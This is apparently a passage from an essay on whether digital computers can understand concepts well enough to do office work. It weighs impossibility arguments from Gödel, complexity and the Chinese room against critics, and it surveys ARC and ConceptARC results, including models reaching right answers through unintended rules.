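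Even if Lucas was right, he would have shown only that a computer cannot establish the truth of one unusual statement about its own program. Accounting does not require anything like that, and even professional mathematicians do nearly all their work within standard axioms that a computer can use. Penrose believed that every kind of understanding depends on the same non-computable insight, which would mean that accounting does too, but Gödel's theorem does not support that extension.

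### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, rest their case on the brain's complexity. Jobst Landgrebe founded a company that sells AI systems to insurers, and Barry Smith is a philosopher, so neither is hostile to the technology. Their argument, slightly simplified, is:

1. AGI requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
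2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. It is impossible to build such models for complex systems.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They apply their conclusion to any AI software that anyone might invent, and say that it could not achieve even the general intelligence of a crow.

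A complex system, in the technical sense used here, gains and loses parts, draws in energy so that it never settles into equilibrium, and behaves differently in different surroundings. The weather and an economy are examples. A mechanical clock is complicated but not complex, because engineers can write equations that predict what it will do. The property of complex systems that matters most for machine learning is that they are non-ergodic, which means roughly that the average over many cases is a poor guide to what happens in one case over time.

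To illustrate this, Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from Ole Peters, who works on the economics of risk. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round:

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But a single player who goes on playing will see about as many losses as wins, so her wealth changes by a typical factor of

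√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

which is a fall of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

Training a network relies on averages too. The procedure makes the mean error on n examples as small as it can:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where f(x) is the network's output for an example x, y is the correct answer and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. A small mean error guarantees good work later only if the later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their surroundings change too much for this ever to be so. A network trained on ten years of travel insurance claims might score very well and then go badly wrong in the first month of a pandemic.

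Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee lapses, but that doesn't prove the network will fail. A claims handler with ten years' experience has no guarantee of coping with a pandemic either. She copes if enough of what she learned still applies, and whether enough still applies for a network has to be tested by experiment. Landgrebe and Smith also say that the human brain is entirely physical and can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. On their view, then, at least one physical system manages this without an exact mathematical model of the world. They would need a separate argument to show that a digital system couldn't.

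Rapaport makes a similar complaint about the premise that complex systems cannot be modelled. "Cannot" might mean that no known mathematical method can model them, or that no such method could exist. The book's evidence mostly supports the weaker claim, and its wording often reflects this, as in the phrase "any known type of mathematical model". But its conclusion needs the stronger claim, and the book contains no proof of that comparable to the one about the halting problem. The book argues that the new mathematics required would have to be more far-reaching than the calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such discoveries would never come. Rapaport regards this as an appeal to authority. The comparison with perpetual motion fails for a related reason, because a perpetual motion machine would break established laws of physics, and nobody has named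 a law that AGI would break.

The criticism by Rapaport that matters most for employment is that useful behaviour does not require an exact model. People built steam engines although nobody could fully analyse the turbulence inside them. A balloonist can fly without tracking the atoms of gas above her head, and a list of their positions would only distract her. For self-driving cars, Landgrebe and Smith ask for the sort of reliability a mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport would count serious accidents and see whether the cars have fewer than human drivers do. He adds that every model, including those in people's heads, leaves out most of the world, and that a mind that tried to take in everything could not act.

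A computer can also simulate a kind of thing without predicting exactly what a particular one will do. A forecaster cannot say to the minute when a given hurricane will reach the coast next week, but she can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, an AI system would have to be a competent accountant, which does not require predicting what a particular accountant will do on Tuesday.

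A defender of the argument could reply that it doesn't require a perfect emulation. Nobody has even a rough mathematical model of how a foraging parrot masters a situation it has never met, so an imperfect emulation is as far off as a perfect one. That may be true of parrots, but it matters for machines only if engineers must model an animal to reproduce its behaviour, which is the premise in dispute. Landgrebe and Smith count text translation among AI's tremendous successes, and engineers achieved it without modelling a translator's brain.

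Their claims about language are easier to test. They regard mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. In passages that Rapaport quotes, they predict that computers will respond to an urgent cry for help with a routine question and will persistently fail to understand puns. They also think it impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network whose replies suit a conversation as a whole. As predictions about typed conversation, these have not held up. Current chatbots can explain most ordinary puns, and they usually answer a plain cry for help with emergency advice. People also sometimes miss puns or freeze in emergencies. In 2023 Rapaport already thought that ChatGPT arguably gave replies appropriate to a whole conversation, although he denied that it understood them.

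In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith still expect machines to fail on sequences of text that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this can't be right. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 fragments, while training texts contain something like 10¹³ fragments. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but almost any long paragraph about a user's own affairs is new to the model, and models routinely answer such paragraphs. The claim is more plausible for situations that are new in kind and not just in wording, and experiments have to decide whether it holds for them.

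A claim about spoken conversation has fared better. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, endorses the book's argument and highlights its example of pauses. The right length for a pause depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, the other person's rank and mood, and whether they have just looked at their phone. A voice system can keep up a conversation without being able to judge any of this. Negotiators need this skill, though proofreaders can manage without it. But the example shows only that the skill is hard to engineer, not that it is impossible.

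### Learning human behaviour from data

By contrast, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, assume that cognition *is* computation, which implies that there is an algorithm that behaves like a human. They claim to prove that nobody could find it by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation s with something b that a person might do in it, both written as strings of ones and zeros. The samples contain no errors, and she may use any method of machine learning, including methods that nobody has invented. Her problem, called AI-by-Learning, is this. Given a limit K on the length of the program and a way of sampling from D, find an algorithm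 A whose program is no longer than K and which, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those that a human might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. The margin ε(n) and the probability of success δ(n) can be small, as long as they don't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

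This requirement is very weak. Suppose that 8 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, so that blind guessing succeeds 0.78% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², Dr Ingenia needs an algorithm that succeeds 0.79% of the time, and she doesn't have to find one on every attempt.

According to their Ingenia Theorem, the problem is nevertheless intractable, in the sense of being "NP-hard". Almost all computer scientists believe that no method can solve such a problem in a time that grows only as a power of n, but nobody has proved it. The rate of growth matters more as problems get bigger. At n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

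The proof works by contradiction and uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone is given a source of paired data and promised that either a short, efficient program predicts the second item of each pair perfectly from the first, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved this problem intractable. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the data several times and test the resulting algorithms on fresh samples. If the best of them beat chance, she would know that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. She would then have solved Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so her method cannot exist.

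Van Rooij and colleagues infer that AI systems produced in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They argue that such systems, however impressive they appear, must go wrong in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who finds them human-like hasn't tested them hard enough.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof is about the wrong distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. They have proved that no method can learn every such distribution, a kind of result that computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. Recorded chess moves, for example, obey the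 rules of chess, which alone exclude most conceivable patterns.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with the labelling of pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning those labels is intractable, yet neural networks learned them in 2012. The same would follow for learning whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey, which is trivially easy. Similarly, a class of puzzles can be hard in general even though many of the puzzles in it are simple.

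To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. They might argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody can learn to predict from examples, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They use pen and paper, and if the data include the written steps, the learning problem may become much easier. A repaired proof would also have to allow for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more readily than others. For example, the networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a design well suited to pictures. Perhaps no design suits human behaviour as a whole, but nobody has proved that, and Guerzhoy notes that nobody has proved the opposite either.

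Ordinary language models also cast doubt on Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. Writing is human behaviour, and a language model that picks the next fragment of text from 50,000 options does vastly better than a random guess. A defender could correctly reply that the theorem describes how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success at one size doesn't contradict it. But then the theorem also doesn't show that situations of the size met in office work are too large.

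### Impossible, too costly or not yet invented

"A computer can't do it" has several meanings, and they lead to very different forecasts. In the strongest sense, it means that no amount of money, speed or ingenuity would produce a program that does the task, as with the halting problem. If Lucas and Penrose were right, matching a human mathematician would be impossible in this sense, and computers would be no more likely to do it by 2100 than by 2030.

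Other problems are solvable but would take too much computation. A program could find perfect play in chess by working through every line, but chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions. Programs that examine a tiny fraction of them still beat every human player. Office work could be similar even if the Ingenia Theorem were repaired, because an employer needs competent work on the cases that come up, not an algorithm guaranteed to learn all human behaviour. Whether competent work is affordable depends on the price of computing and how efficiently systems learn, and both have changed a great deal since the 1950s.

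Powered flight was possible in 1850, and with the right design it would not have been especially expensive, but nobody had the design. Most of the evidence that Landgrebe and Smith offer puts AGI in the same position, even if they describe it differently. A sceptic can reasonably hold this view without a theorem proving that AGI is impossible. But that sceptic can no longer claim that the machine can never exist, and has to argue instead that the missing method will take more than seventy years to find.

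## What conceptual understanding is and whether office work requires it

If no theorem rules out a digital computer that does office work, the sceptic's case depends on conceptual understanding, which means grasping a concept well enough to use and explain it. This definition leaves open what "grasping" a concept involves, and much of the disagreement about machines comes from that ambiguity.

A bookkeeper who understands what a debt is recognises a customer's deposit as one, even if nobody has called it that, because the firm will have to give it back. She infers that the firm is worth less than it appears from its bank balance, and she can explain this to the owner. She also has the experience of understanding. Functional understanding covers what she can do with the concept and how she represents it internally, while conscious understanding also includes the experience. The two normally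 occur together in people, so we use one word for both in everyday speech.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that some people think a running program could create understanding without creating consciousness. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) does not use the word "understanding", to avoid disputes about what words mean.

The sceptic's premise about computers is easiest to defend if "understanding" means conscious understanding. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) still finds no generally accepted argument that any part of cognition is beyond computation, but he allows that conscious experience might be an exception. The best-known argument that a program cannot produce understanding also draws on what a person would experience while carrying out the program.

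### Searle's Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers will say that he didn't eat it, although this isn't in the story. Schank's program could give the same kind of answer, using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

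Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in two more batches, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. He doesn't know that the three batches are background information, a story, and questions about the story, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually the rules and his skill in following them become so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running these rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either. The program has syntax, or rules about the shapes of symbols, but no semantics, or meanings for the symbols.

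Searle says that machines can obviously think, because brains are machines, though people often take his argument to show the opposite. He also allows that some other chemistry might produce understanding, which he regards as an empirical question. He denies only that running the right program is enough by itself. He thinks this holds even for a program that simulates a brain, because a man could in principle carry out the simulation by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

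According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a larger system, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If a defender says the man now contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese, Searle replies that the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which.

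This answer is weaker than it looks. The man can tell us what he himself understands, but he might be unable to detect what a program running in his head understands, just as people cannot introspect the processes that let them recognise a face. Searle is more persuasive when he says that correct answers alone don't prove the system understands, because whether they prove it is the point in dispute.

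The "robot reply" puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to the world. Searle again puts himself in the computer's place. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and learns no Chinese from it. He also points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

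*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that the main replies all argue about what in the room understands without defining understanding, so Searle can always say that whatever they point to doesn't really understand. It also argues that the rulebook must contain a method of multiplication, because a Chinese speaker can ask the room for the product of any two numbers, and no finite list of answers covers every pair. If asked for four times thirty-seven, the man can follow the method and return the symbols for 148 without knowing that they are numerals. In the functional sense, the room has at least some grasp of multiplication, even if nobody in it experiences doing a sum.

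### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked whether a machine could behave intelligently without any internal process that deserves to be called intelligent. He imagined a machine taking a Turing test that lasts an hour. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers list every one in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

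The machine always replies sensibly, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every good remark it makes. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He accepts that a machine built by people could be intelligent if it had its own methods of learning and solving problems, even if it didn't work as a human does.

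The usual objection is that nobody could build the table. Block considers an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a good reply for his purpose, but the prediction about jobs concerns machines that people can build. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports a similar response from Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say that Turing needed his test to work only in the actual world.

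McDermott questions whether the table would be unintelligent. If researchers had a working computer model of a human mind, they could run it on every possible conversation in advance and store its replies in the table. The table would then be an optimised version of the model, and McDermott sees no reason to deny it any mental states we would grant the model. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

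Language models cannot merely be looking up their responses in Block's sense, though critics often suspect them of doing so. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers could not store even a tiny fraction of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so when it responds sensibly to a long and unfamiliar exchange, it must be working out at least part of the response. But this doesn't show that it works the response out well. Block suggests that a smaller table combined with conversational tricks might fool many judges. Researchers need to study a system's internal workings as well as its answers to find out whether it relies on such tricks, which is why functional understanding includes how a system represents things.

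### The dictionary and the octopus

Searle's complaint that the symbols in the room mean nothing to the man raises the question of how symbols get their meaning. Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), compared a purely symbolic system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. He proposed grounding the names of categories in sensory input, so that "horse" is linked to the look of horses and not just to other words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's criticism, unlike Searle's, applied only to symbolic AI, the kind with hand-coded rules, and that he hoped to solve the problem by combining symbols with neural networks.

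Thirty years later, *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applied a similar argument to language models, claiming that a system trained only on linguistic form (the text itself) has no way to learn meaning. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is so good at finding statistical patterns that it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts B off and answers A in B's place.

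The octopus handles small talk well. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on the paper, describes the situations that are supposed to expose it. In one, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. In another, an angry bear is chasing A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks for advice. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, a stick or a bear, so it supposedly has nothing useful to say.

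As a prediction about behaviour, this has fared badly. Current chatbots give usable advice about bears and can discuss the design of a catapult the user has just invented. Bender and Koller's defenders can reply that the octopus overheard only two people, whereas a language model trains on a vast amount of text that includes many discussions of bears. Many recent models also train on images and on people's ratings of their answers, so they have learned from more than form. But these differences also suggest that the thought experiment was misleading because it gave the octopus so little text. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large bodies of text mirror the world to some extent, and concludes that language models already understand language in an elementary sense.

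*Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and the speaker's communicative intent. If a chatbot has no intentions, then by this definition even good advice can't show that it has learned meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue on similar grounds that chatbots' sentences have no literal meaning, but they accept that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from them, just as people learn the temperature from a thermometer that has no intentions. An employer could therefore accept their argument and still rely on a chatbot's draft.

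In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) says he is surprised by what ChatGPT can do but denies that it understands, because nothing directly connects its words to the things they refer to. He suggests that language at very large scale has regularities that partly make up for this missing connection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over whether models understand what they read and write.

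Grounding matters for office work only if lacking it leads to mistakes. Many concepts in a contract, such as "liability" and "deadline", have little to do with how anything looks or feels, and human accountants also learn them mostly from words. An insurance assessor judging whether a photograph shows water damage does need to connect words with how things look. Engineers can give a model at least some of that connection by training it on images, although Searle would say that this only brings more symbols into the room.

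### Know-how that people cannot write down

Hubert Dreyfus raised a different objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), arguing that expertise is not mainly a matter of following rules. For example, a learner driver might change gear at a speed the instructor has specified, but an experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and the feel of the road, and usually couldn't state a rule that covers everything she does. Ragnar Fjelland revived the argument in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020). He held that people learn much of what they know by having bodies and living among other people.

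A network can be trained without anyone writing know-how down as rules, but it can only learn know-how that leaves some trace in the examples or in how people score its attempts. An experienced auditor may notice that a finance director hesitates before answering a question about unsold stock, and decide to visit the warehouse. The audit file will record the visit but probably not the hesitation, so a system trained on thousands of audit files would learn that auditors sometimes visit warehouses, without learning what prompted them to go. Recordings of meetings might help, if clients agreed to them, and so might letting a system work alongside auditors and learn from the results. This part of the objection is therefore now about data and access. It could delay machines for a long time in jobs that depend on reading people, but it doesn't show that a digital computer cannot do them.

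One might also say that a machine's successes don't show skill. A commenter on Leiter Reports contrasts an experienced painter with a child who happens to make the same brush movements. The commenter takes skill to be a disposition to succeed *intentionally*, which involves representing one action as a means to another. They see no barrier in principle to AI systems doing this, and think we can ask whether such systems do it without first settling whether they are conscious.

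Dreyfus and Fjelland also claim that computers have no part in human life, and training doesn't resolve that objection. Brian Cantwell Smith developed a version of it in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and applied it to learning systems as well as hand-coded ones. He distinguishes reckoning, which is calculation, however sophisticated, from judgement. Joshua Schrier's 2021 review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, describes judgement as dispassionate, deliberate thought, guided by ethical commitments, that leads to action appropriate to the situation. Smith thinks existing and proposed AI systems can only reckon, because they don't "give a damn" about the outcome.

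In Schrier's example, a system labels a picture as a cat. It would be much harder for it to refuse to apply the label because the animal would then become dinner, while knowing that the refusal might offend the host. Living things have a stake in getting the world right because mistakes can kill them. Smith holds that having a stake is also necessary for being accountable. Schrier notes that Smith doesn't rule out genuine artificial intelligence in theory. But Smith objects that nothing in current methods gives a machine a stake, and that more data or computing power won't supply one.

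### An accountant and a contract that no standard foresaw

An accountant's work offers a good test of the premise that white-collar jobs require understanding, especially when the rules run out. Suppose that a town's power supply runs short on very hot afternoons. The town pays a data-centre company $1.2 million in advance, and in return the company must switch off its machines whenever the temperature passes 38°C during the next four years. If a summer has fewer than ten such days, the company owes the town's schools free computing time. No accounting standard mentions an arrangement like this, and the company's accountant has to decide how to report it. Her work has five parts:

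1. **Classify the contract.** It could be a service, like a maintenance contract under which an engineer stands ready to come. It also resembles a bet on the weather, and part of it might be an advance sale of computing time.
2. **Infer the consequences.** If the company earns the money by standing ready, it reports $300,000 of income a year. If it earns everything on signing, it reports $1.2 million in the first year and nothing in the next three. Suppose that its other business breaks even and its bank requires a yearly profit of at least $250,000. Spreading the income satisfies the bank every year, while reporting it all at once breaks the condition in three years out of four.
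3. **Notice what is missing.** The contract doesn't specify whose thermometer counts or what happens if the company sells the building.
4. **Justify the treatment.** An auditor who prefers another treatment will ask why the thermometer clause doesn't change the answer.
5. **Take responsibility.** She signs the accounts, and has to correct them and answer for them if they turn out to be wrong.

Classifying the contract clearly takes functional understanding. She has to see that the town is mainly paying the company to stand ready, and that the temperature only determines when the company must act. Someone who only matched words might see "temperature" and file the contract with weather insurance. To work out the consequences, she has to know how concepts such as income and profit relate to each other. Noticing the missing clauses is probably the hardest part for a machine, because nothing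 in the text draws attention to them. To find them, she has to picture how the arrangement will work over four summers in enough detail to see where it could go wrong.

None of this seems to need conscious understanding. Suppose the auditor receives her memo and can send her as many questions as he likes. He checks whether her reasons support the treatment and whether her answers stay consistent when he changes the facts. He can do this without observing her experience of grasping the contract. Perhaps humans can handle unfamiliar cases only because they are conscious, as some theories of consciousness suggest. If the same were true of machines, a machine without consciousness would give worse answers, and the auditor could discover that from the answers.

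Responsibility is the best candidate for an exception, and Smith's argument applies to it. Part of taking responsibility is checking the work and correcting mistakes, which is functional. Another part is being liable, which depends on the law and on having something to lose. Liability doesn't require consciousness either, since companies pay fines and damages but have no experiences beyond those of their staff. The public might still insist that whoever signs must be capable of shame. Then the obstacle would be the machine's status, and a human could sign accounts that the machine had prepared.

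The remaining possible requirement is caring about the outcome. An accountant who cares will check a doubtful figure again late in the evening, and she will refuse when her manager wants to report all $1.2 million this year to increase his bonus. If caring requires conscious concern, and if only someone who cares behaves in this way, the job does require consciousness. But the employer and the public need the behaviour, and people can test whether a system with no concern for the outcome can keep it up under pressure, for instance by having managers press it to make a false entry.

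### The dilemma for the sceptic

The sceptic says that white-collar work requires understanding and that digital computers cannot have it. If this means conscious understanding, Searle's own example counts against the claim that the work requires it. The man in the room answers every question as well as a native speaker, without understanding Chinese. If the questions were about the town's contract, his answers would be good enough for the auditor. Searle could consistently accept that a computer might do all of an accountant's paperwork, because his target is the claim that the program would literally have a mind. He says he has no objection to "weak AI", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that computers only simulate thought, and simulated thought might satisfy an employer who needs accounting done.

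If the sceptic means functional understanding, the premise about work is very plausible, as the accountant's case shows. But then neither the Chinese room nor Block's table supports the premise about computers. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, so his example cannot show that computers are bad at applying concepts, and Block never claims that every machine must work like his table. We would then need experiments to find out whether a digital computer can apply concepts to new cases, draw inferences from them and explain them.

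Searle only imagines a program that works perfectly, and he doesn't claim that anyone could write one. A sceptic can therefore accept that perfect answers without conscious understanding are logically possible, but hold that any real system without such understanding will always make mistakes that a competent professional would not. This position is coherent, but a sceptic who takes it can no longer claim to have proved that computers can never do the work. It also has to be judged by the mistakes that systems actually make.

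### Imitation and the unforeseen case

The sceptic's best answer is that imitation fails when the imitator meets something it has never seen. The physicist Richard Feynman described a human example in his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* While teaching in Brazil in the early 1950s, he found that his students could recite the law describing how reflected light becomes polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate mainly in one direction. But they couldn't tell him how to find out which direction of vibration a single piece of polarising filter let through. He told them to look at the light reflected from the bay outside, and they still said nothing, although the law gave the answer. They had memorised that it applied to light reflected from "a medium with an index", without connecting the phrase to water. They did well in examinations because the questions used the same phrases as the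 lectures.

A system that had learned accountancy in this way might pass every professional exam and then mishandle the town's contract. *AI Doesn't Know What It's Doing*, an essay in *First Things*, makes the more general claim that AI suits narrowly defined tasks but is very ill suited to tasks that require spontaneous decisions in uncertain environments. It says most tasks are of this second kind.

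Feynman's students were presumably conscious and knew what it was like to understand something. But they couldn't connect a law to the bay in front of them, so they lacked functional understanding. Their case therefore supports the claim that good work requires understanding, but only the functional kind, which people can test. It also shows that people sometimes learn by rote, so an occasional failure of this kind doesn't prove that a machine has no understanding at all.

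Philosophers on Leiter Reports disagree about how to describe the supposed limit. One commenter sees strong theoretical reasons to believe that language models only interpolate, meaning they fill in gaps between examples they have seen and cannot go beyond them. This commenter adds that most human work, including most science, is also interpolation. Another replies that the distinction is hard to apply to systems whose inputs vary in very many ways, because almost every new input then lies outside the examples by the usual definitions. It would be more useful to specify some unfamiliar cases and test the systems on them.

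Rapaport recalls that Turing compared his test to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Rapaport also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. A friendly user might accept the first plausible paragraph about the contract. An aggressive examiner would replace the town with a hospital and the hot afternoons with cold nights, and check that the accounting treatment stays the same. Then she would change the contract so that the company keeps the money even if it never switches anything off, and check that the treatment changes.

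To support the sceptic, the results would have to show that newly invented contracts reduce a system's accuracy more than they reduce accountants', since such contracts may be harder for anyone. Suppose that accountants get 90% of ordinary contracts right and 75% of new ones, while a system gets 95% and 40%. The system's much larger fall would suggest that it had relied on resemblance to familiar cases. The sceptic's case would be stronger if later systems improved only on ordinary contracts, or if questioning showed that their correct answers rested on irrelevant details. It would be weaker if systems did about as well as accountants on contracts written after the systems' training ended, especially if researchers also found that the systems represented a liability internally in the same way whatever the contract was about. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026)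 reports evidence on both sides, with models solving some tasks once thought to require humanlike cognition and failing at others in revealing ways.

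## Whether today's systems form and use concepts

Researchers can test whether a system understands a concept in the functional sense by giving it unfamiliar problems that call for the concept, or by looking inside the network for something that corresponds to it. They have done both many times, though often with models that are now outdated.

### Grid puzzles

The best-known problems of this kind come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to depend only on basic knowledge, for example that the world contains separate objects and that they can be counted, so that he could compare people and machines fairly.

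Language models usually receive the grids as numbers, with each number from 0 to 9 standing for a colour. In this very small example, each starting grid is a single row:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 5 5 2 5 5 | 2 |
| Second demonstration | 1 3 8 | 3 |
| Test | 4 6 9 | ? |

The rule is to keep only the middle cell, so the answer is 6. Real puzzles can have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, with rules such as removing the top and bottom objects or filling in an enclosed area.

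Machines did badly at ARC (now called ARC-AGI-1) for years. A 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a program that could solve more than 85% of a hidden set of 100 puzzles, and the best entry solved about 54%. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a preview version of o3, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering, later got 76% on a different set of 100 puzzles, and 88% when it used more computation. People average 64% on a somewhat easier set.

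The harder ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. In May of that year o3 scored 3.0% on it, while human test-takers averaged 60%. By July 2026 another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a verified score of 92.5%. Anyone who took the 3.0% as proof that language models cannot work out a new rule from a few examples had to give up that argument within about fourteen months. (ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, uses interactive games.)

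But the 92.5% score measures only whether the final grids were right. Developers have good reasons to train their models on similar puzzles, and models may have learned methods that work only in the usual format. In preliminary experiments, Beger and his colleagues found signs that models were overfitted to the standard way of writing ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as numbers. To learn more, researchers have to look at how a model gets its answers.

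### Right answers from the wrong rule

Some of Chollet's puzzles are hard even for people, and many combine several ideas. In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier problems about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives the first results. People got 91% right, the winner of an ARC competition on the website Kaggle got 52%, and GPT-4 got 25%.

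Machines have since surpassed those scores. When Beger and colleagues gave the problems to o3 in 2025, as numbers and with the option of running its own Python code, it got 75.6% right, against 73% for people. They counted only first attempts, which is probably the main reason the human score was lower than before. They also asked the models to state the rule they had used, and sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the demonstrations through some other pattern, and those that didn't fit the demonstrations.

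One problem was a version of the middle-cell puzzle above. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, solved it with a bizarre rule: take the second smallest of the numbers that occur least often, or the only one if there is just one. This rule also fits both demonstrations in the small example and gives the right answer, 6. But if the test row were 6 2 9, the rule would still give 6, although the middle cell is 2.

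About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4, and about 7% for people. A model might not have used the rule it stated, but the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

The human figure is uncertain because about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been shortcuts, the human total would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the real difference could be much smaller than 27% against 7%. The people also saw coloured pictures, which would not lead anyone to sort the colours by number, while treating them as quantities is more understandable for a solver that sees only digits.

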